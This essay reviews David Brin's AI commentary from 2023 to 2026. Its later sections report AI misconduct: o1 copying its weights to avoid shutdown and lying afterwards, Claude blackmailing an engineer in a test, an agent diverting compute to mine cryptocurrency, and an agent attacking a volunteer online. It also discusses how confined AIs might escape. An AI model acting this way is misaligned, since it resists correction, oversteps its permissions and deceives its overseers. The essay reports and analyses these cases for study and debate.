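Brin replied on his blog to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in May 2025, four months before it came out. He was judging the title and Yudkowsky's earlier writing. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the book's argument is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI share human interests.

Brin says Yudkowsky and Soares's warning deserves serious attention, but he objects to their remedy. He argues that if anyone could build a lethal AI in a basement, only total surveillance of the planet could prevent it. That surveillance would need AI, which could then take over the surveillance system. Yudkowsky and Soares would start more narrowly, with international monitoring of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Brin's objection becomes stronger if better software lets people build dangerous systems with fewer chips, because inspectors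 would then have to watch many more people.

He also claims that Yudkowsky can never be persuaded to consider rivalry among AIs, "even in order to criticize it". But Yudkowsky had criticized it three years earlier in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), where he argued that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code and coordinate. That objection applies only to very capable AIs, so rivalry might still help until AIs reach that level. Brin never says how people would know when they had.

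After the book's release, Brin did not address its argument in his October 2025 posts on AI. In the Metro Silicon Valley extract, he calls the title great for sales and promises to return to the authors' demands.

### Cheerful company

Brin likes optimists "far better than gloomists" and gives them better odds, but he says it isn't his job to dwell on happy outcomes. He usually qualifies his praise for them. He recommended *Impromptu*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's book of conversations with GPT-4, as more realistic than the calls for a moratorium, but rejected any suggestion that the model was sapient. Brin said Max More, who works on preserving people at low temperatures for future revival, made good points about AI's benefits. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil again predicted human-level AI by 2029, Brin reported the prediction and asked where the "Machines of Loving Grace" were, a reference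 to Richard Brautigan's poem about kindly computers.

He gave his reasons more fully when he discussed an essay in *Noema* on how AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting more workers do expert tasks. "Well... maybe," Brin wrote. He argued that if people and machines end up fighting over a fixed supply of resources, whoever is best at seizing them will win, however useful the tools are. He wants to know what incentives would let most people gain. Still, he is hopeful about what people will contribute. In May 2023 he suggested that everyone is good at wanting things, and that machines could supply the skill to carry out those wishes.

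Brin says little about accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. In July 2023 he mentioned the investor Marc Andreessen, alongside Hoffman, as someone who expected AI to amplify human intelligence. Three months later Andreessen published a manifesto that Fortune (2023) described as a defense of infinite growth and a tirade against institutions and risk management. Brin did not respond to it in his main AI posts of 2024 and 2025. In April 2025 he mocked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other "would-be lords" who planned to guide the new era with software they owned, and in May he dismissed "capitalistic laissez faire" in a single phrase. His view that markets need constant maintenance puts him at odds with Andreessen, but he did not argue the point.

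### Rules, referees and speed

Brin makes two arguments against relying on regulators. In March 2024 he wrote that changes in AI would accelerate until even the most agile regulators were left behind, grasping at answers "like a tree sloth". His second argument, from his 2018 reply to Feng Xiang, is that central control leads to error. Besides the Soviet case, he cited Japan, whose planners mastered making consumer goods but failed in the more advanced economy that followed.

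Chinese practice is less centralized than the theory Brin attacks. In the blog's comments in April 2025, Duncan Cairncross argued that Beijing sets the conditions and leaves the details to markets. China's AI industry, with its competing private companies, fits that description fairly well.

Brin also accepts that competition among AIs needs government. In July 2023 a reader approved of such competition but said laws would have to prevent an arms race, because "competitive games need rules and referees". Brin agreed "at all levels". He wrote that politics is how people compete to find policies they can then establish together. Under his scheme, someone would have to set the rewards and decide when an AI has become too large.

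The two positions are compatible if Brin objects only to certain kinds of rules. A regulator who tries to list every forbidden action must keep up with each new model, but a rule requiring every powerful AI to have a known identity, or owners to declare what they own, could stay the same for years. Courts similarly use slow-changing procedures to handle fast-changing arguments. Brin never quite draws this distinction, and it would not solve every problem, because referees would still have to decide particular cases.

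Michael C. Rush posted criticisms generated by the chatbot Pi, including the objection that the governing body would need its own overseer, which leads to an infinite regress. Brin replied that Pi did not understand. A better answer would have been that democracies have no final overseer, because courts, voters, legislators and journalists all watch one another. But that works only if each can follow what the others are doing. Brin believes that people will be unable to judge AI decisions quickly or clearly, so human referees would depend on explanations from the AIs they were refereeing.

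*The Seldon Paradox, our faulty memories* (Brin, 2025) discusses the Collingridge dilemma, named after the philosopher David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Brin notes that many people hope AI will solve the problem for them, which would mean trusting inexperienced machines to manage the upheaval they cause. His own plan faces the same dilemma. Governments would need to require identities and rewards before AI companies became too powerful to resist, but at that stage governments would know least about which rules worked.

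Brin seldom tests his views on actual legislation. The only bill he mentions in his main AI posts is Canada's online harms bill, which would have let judges confine people whom they feared might commit hate crimes. He compared it with the "Probationers" in his novel *Sundiver* and mocked the idea of trusting the government with that power, but this had little to do with regulating AI. When he attacked regulation in August 2024, he did not mention California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that legislators passed within the following week and the governor later vetoed. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers at AI companies. In May 2025 Brin complained that none of AI's creators had recommended whistleblower rewards or similar methods. He wanted AIs to inform on other AIs, which is a different proposal, but he could have treated bills like SB 1047 as a start.

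By late 2026, Brin's forecast that regulators would be left behind had proved partly right. The US Congress had still passed no general law on the most advanced AI. But governments could act quickly against a particular product. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks. China's rules for generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, and the European Union's requirements for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

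## Language models and their makers, and what changed by 2025

In the spring of 2023 Brin argued that language models talk convincingly without being aware of anything. He relied on an essay published that February by Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur. *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* explains that the program estimates which word or fragment could come next, adds one of the likelier candidates to the text, and repeats the process. In April Brin concluded that this method involves no consciousness, desire or planning. In May he cited Wolfram again when he likened the models to the lookup tables of Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that matched typed phrases to stock replies.

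Wolfram's essay explains why a language model could not be a lookup table. With 40,000 common words there are 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion possible triples, so most sequences never occur in any text that people have written. A model has to estimate probabilities for sentences that were not in its training data, which it can do only by learning general patterns.

### Planning, awareness and desire

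Later research has undercut Brin's claim about planning by showing that a program that produces one word at a time can still prepare for a word several steps ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the internal activity of one of the company's Claude models as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it had already activated "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

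Brin also wrote in April 2023 that the models' processes have "zero overlap with any theory of consciousness". In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) describes several theories that do overlap. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a mind broadcasts it to many specialized parts at once, and some defenders think self-driving cars could meet that standard after a few changes. Schwitzgebel reads integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts affect each other, as implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. These theories contradict one another, so they don't show that a chatbot feels anything, but specialists dispute the claim that Brin stated as settled.

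In April 2023 Brin expected other kinds of AI to supply what language models lack, perhaps a "core sapience" that would use the models as its eyes, ears and voice. Progress since then has come largely from training the language models themselves with rewards and giving them tools. In an older essay on the routes to AI, Brin put neural networks and learning from rewards on the same route, so by his own classification the missing ingredient, if there was one, has so far come from the route language models were already on.

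Desire matters more to his picture of the future. Wolfram had asked what would be left for people to do, and answered that somebody must still choose the goals. Brin's idea that people will supply the desire answers the same question, and he added that no machine can do it "at all". The idea is generous, because it gives everyone a role that requires no talent. But in May 2026 Brin reported that an agent affiliated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. The incident weakens his division of labor, which depends on machines waiting for people to tell them what to pursue. It doesn't refute his claim about feelings, because a program can pursue a goal without feeling a desire for it.

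### Why the date matters less to Brin

Brin expects persuasive imitations to arrive before conscious machines, so he cares more about how people react to the imitations than about when a machine becomes conscious. In July 2023 he wrote that we may never know when that happens or happened, and he wants people to be patient in the meantime.

Brin returned to the problem in April 2025, discussing two rules that John Last quotes in his *Noema* essay. One, from the psychologist Euan Macphail, is that when in doubt we must treat a creature as though it feels. The other, Morgan's canon, is a principle from the study of animal behavior that we shouldn't assume consciousness when something simpler would explain what we see. Brin doubted that short maxims could settle the matter. He also wondered whether consciousness is "way over-rated", a side effect that only a few intelligent beings have, as in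 Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*.

Patience is easy to recommend if the machines feel nothing. But if some of them suffer, waiting could prolong their suffering, and when it began matters a great deal to them. Macphail's rule is risky too, because a company could cite its product's feelings to stop regulators from switching it off. Brin's advice helps people avoid sympathizing too soon, but he offers no way to tell when sympathy is warranted.

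### Three forecasts

In May 2023 Brin called it "pretty absurd" to think that GPT-5 would be true artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He believed a rumor that OpenAI would release it that December, though Sam Altman had said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet. The model came out in August 2025, and Altman said it lacked something important, the ability to keep learning while in use. Two months later, *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compared models with a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

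Brin was right about GPT-5, but his reason was poor. Someone who thought of language models as elaborate lookup tables would not have expected them to improve so much between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or to find security flaws at the "prodigious rate" that Brin attributed to Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026.

His second forecast was that such programs would "render extinct all talk" of Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a demanding version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges exchanged text messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who used slang, and 36 percent of the time without that role. They chose Eliza, to which Brin had compared the models, 23 percent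 of the time. The models now pass, as he predicted. People still talk about the test, but passing it has persuaded few researchers that a machine thinks.

The third forecast is the hardest to judge. Brin expected millions of people to mistake the programs for conscious beings and start demanding rights for them, a new phase of the "empathy crisis" he had been predicting since 2017. Belief that AI is conscious seems to be common but not firm. Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues published a national survey in 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. In their 2023 data, one in five American adults thought that some existing AI was sentient, which would be roughly 50 million people. In another 2025 study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. The median member of the public gave only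 a 5 percent chance that AI with subjective experience existed by 2024, and the median AI researcher gave 1 percent.

Demands for rights are much rarer. In the survey by Anthis and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, which is still hypothetical, but 69 percent wanted to ban it altogether. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported on the United Foundation of AI Rights, a group of three people and seven chatbots. Utah had already passed a law in 2024 barring legal personhood for AI.

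Attachment to particular chatbots has had more effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, describing the loss of a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. That same month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned that many people would soon believe in AI consciousness strongly enough to campaign for AI citizenship. Brin had forecast almost exactly this in his IBM talk eight years earlier, and Suleyman still described it as something to come.

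By 2026 prominent people and institutions had taken up the question of whether AI could be conscious. The biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days with Claude and asked what more a machine could do to show it was conscious. Brin mocked him, although Tony Fisk, a regular commenter, pointed out that Dawkins was reporting an experiment on his own reactions. The 2026 newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* reports that Longview Philanthropy was funding research on possible AI sentience, and that Pope Leo XIV took up AI consciousness in his encyclical. So Brin was right about the direction of opinion and the number of believers, but a mass movement for machine rights had not appeared.

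### News from the laboratories

Brin usually gives news from AI labs a sentence or two and uses it to support a point he has made before. In August 2024 he mentioned an Anthropic feature that would let anyone build an assistant to handle email or vet purchases, and complained that nobody was discussing how this would affect advertising, which pays for much of the internet. His description fits "tool use", which Anthropic had opened to developers in May. A developer tells Claude which outside programs are available, Claude replies with a request to run one of them, and the developer's software runs it.

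The question about advertising was a good one, though publishers had been raising it since Google began putting AI summaries above its search results that spring. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits where a summary appeared, compared with 15 percent where none did. Fewer clicks mean that fewer people see the advertisements on the linked pages.

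Brin relied more on a test of OpenAI's o1. In May 2025 he wrote that the model had tried to copy itself when it expected to be shut down, and he called this another "I told you so!" The evaluation group Apollo Research had run the test for OpenAI in 2024. It gave o1 a goal, urged the model to pursue it, and left notes for it to find about a coming replacement. In about 2 percent of runs, o1 tried to copy files that it took for its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

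Brin made this the fifth of his seven steps, as evidence that AIs already evade criticism just as kings did. But avoiding shutdown is not the same as avoiding criticism. He did not mention a more relevant result from Apollo, which found that when testers questioned o1 after it had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of its answers.

In October 2025 Brin brought up shutdown tests again, in reply to Mohamad Tarifi, a Google researcher. Tarifi had suggested that an AI would be like a saint because it has no amygdala and so no fear. Brin replied that experiments with models threatened with shutdown seemed to indicate the opposite. He did not name an experiment, but the best known was Anthropic's.

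Anthropic described the blackmail test in May 2025, in the safety report it published with Claude Opus 4. The testers told the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. According to the report, the testers had left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email.

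In May 2026 Brin called the episode "a bit of a red herring". He had paused a *60 Minutes* broadcast to read the text on a screen in Anthropic's office, and concluded that a developer had "inadvertently prompted" the blackmail. The prompt did matter, but Anthropic had built the scenario on purpose, as it had said a year earlier, and the instructions did not tell Claude to blackmail anyone. *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's follow-up study of June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies and found similar behavior in most of them. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, the models almost never behaved this way.

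Brin's new caution also applies to o1, because its testers supplied the goal and the threat too, but he has not withdrawn that example. The experiments do offer an answer to Tarifi, but it doesn't depend on the system feeling fear. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being replaced, because it can't achieve that goal afterward.

Brin called another case "the real thing". In early 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. Brin allowed that a bad prompt might explain this too. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and shared its instructions, which included holding strong opinions and not backing down. The agent seems to have chosen to attack Shambaugh on its own, while playing a character that a person had written for it.

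He was more wrong about a study of hidden signals. He described language models passing traits to new models they were training, even against instructions, much as living things find a way to reproduce. The result resembles *Subliminal Learning* (2025) by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. They told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named owls as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect is strange and worrying, but the researchers, not the first model, trained the copy, and the effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different bases. The study shows that filtering data can fail to remove a trait, but it gives no evidence that the first model was trying to reproduce.

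### What changed from year to year

Brin repeats himself so often that he can seem to have changed his mind when he takes up a new subject. The change looks smaller once his new points are separated from the old ones.

| Year | New in the posts | Already there before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The attack on the moratorium petition; the soul kernel and individuation | Rival AIs as the remedy; the empathy crisis |
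| 2024 | Reports from talks to AI and security specialists; the reply to Schmidt | The complaint that experts ignore competition |
| 2025 | Laboratory tests as evidence; pieces of the coming book; open difficulty with consciousness | The three formats; AIs as children to raise |

In 2024 Brin took the proposal to the people he had been criticizing. *DAVID BRIN's public speaking & consulting appearances* lists a talk on individuation at the Panama conference in February and a keynote at RSA, a large computer security conference, in May. He had already complained in mid-2023 that in twenty years of conferences he had heard no other idea that could produce a soft landing.

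Brin also looked for scientific support. In *Updates*, a 2024 post, he described an artificial network whose long-distance connections were slower and used more energy. While learning to solve mazes, it developed highly connected hubs, as brains do. Brin saw an overlap with his wish to anchor each top AI to a physical place. The overlap is slight, because the experiment concerned how distance shapes a network's wiring and did not address identity or honesty.

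The "fifth format" of May 2025, in which people raise AIs as their children, restates the childhood route to AI that Brin had favored years earlier, including in *Preparing for our Posthuman Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation. His confidence about minds did change in 2025. In October, with his book 90 percent finished, he admitted that he dreaded the chapter on consciousness, and that giving AIs reasons to behave well is very different from understanding how they think "or even possibly feel", whereas in April 2023 he had seen nothing in them to understand. He also returned to the theme of empathy in a 2025 essay in the Terasem Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, titled with a question about whether AI will "tug at our hearts".

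Politics took up much of his attention that year. In a post on the page headed by *His 'cool' obsession isn't ICE or icy Greenland* (Brin, 2026), he apologizes for the long gap since his last science update and says he had turned to defending the Enlightenment. The small number of AI posts that year therefore doesn't show that he had lost interest in AI.

### The book and the posts of 2026

*AIlien Minds* came out in March 2026 as an e-book and in print on demand, so that Brin could keep revising it. Some of the book reuses earlier writing. The extract in Metro Silicon Valley repeats his April 2023 passage on the Asilomar moratorium almost word for word, and adds a mention of a 2017 AI conference held there.

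According to Claude's summary, which Brin called accurate, the book compares the digital world to an ecosystem. It argues that AIs need boundaries, just as living cells need membranes to be individuals, because an organism that takes over everything destroys its ecosystem. The book also proposes "disputation arenas", formal contests modeled on courts and scientific review, in which rivals would test AI systems and plans for governing them. Brin expects the contests to be worthwhile whether they end in a clear win, a compromise or even a productive stalemate.

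That summary also moved Brin some way from likening language models to Eliza. A reader, Richard Bliss, had asked ChatGPT about the book, and Brin (2026), in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, complained that it missed the three formats and the question of how to reward accountability. Bliss then showed Claude the book in 73 screenshots, together with ChatGPT's answers and Brin's complaints. Brin (2026), in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, wrote that Claude had caught about half of his key points, compared with perhaps 5 percent for ChatGPT, and that its fresh phrases "kind of resist" the idea of mere auto-complete. He admitted that the comparison was unfair. Claude had read Brin's own list of what a good summary should contain, so its agreement with him proves little.

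In January 2026 Brin asked what political system AIs would choose if they, rather than people, made the choice. He argued that they might divide power, because open competition has produced more wealth and discovery than any hierarchy. He added that they would notice that the sky shows no sign of other civilizations. They might infer that most intelligent species end up under a single stagnant authority, and decide to try the harder path of dividing power. He wrote that he was making this case to the AIs that would scan the post. He had already referred to AI readers in May 2023, when he joked that only they were still reading, and two months later he wrote that "higher minds" would see his logic.

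The argument from the empty sky is ingenious but weak. Life may be rare, or signals may be hard to detect, and an AI could learn nothing about government from either. The argument from wealth has a deeper problem, because Brin's own account of history includes many rulers who could have had richer countries but preferred secure thrones. An AI in their position would need a reason to choose differently. Seeing the benefits would not be enough, because they would go mostly to others.

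In his May 2026 post, Brin considered the opposite approach, confinement. A company had begun to offer Google's Gemini on a single server with no outside connection, where it vanishes when the owner unplugs the server. Brin warned that isolation creates "incentives for escape". Most confined AIs would stay confined, but some would eventually get out and become the ancestors of all that followed. For this selection to work, an escaped program must find computers to run on, copy itself, and pass on whatever helped it get out. A sealed server makes the first escape less likely, and each failed attempt gives the owners a chance to repair the weakness. But Brin is right that one success could matter more than many failures, if the copies spread. His own plan carries the same danger, because an AI that must return to its soul kernel for inspection also has a reason to escape, unless it can gain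 more by returning than by staying away.
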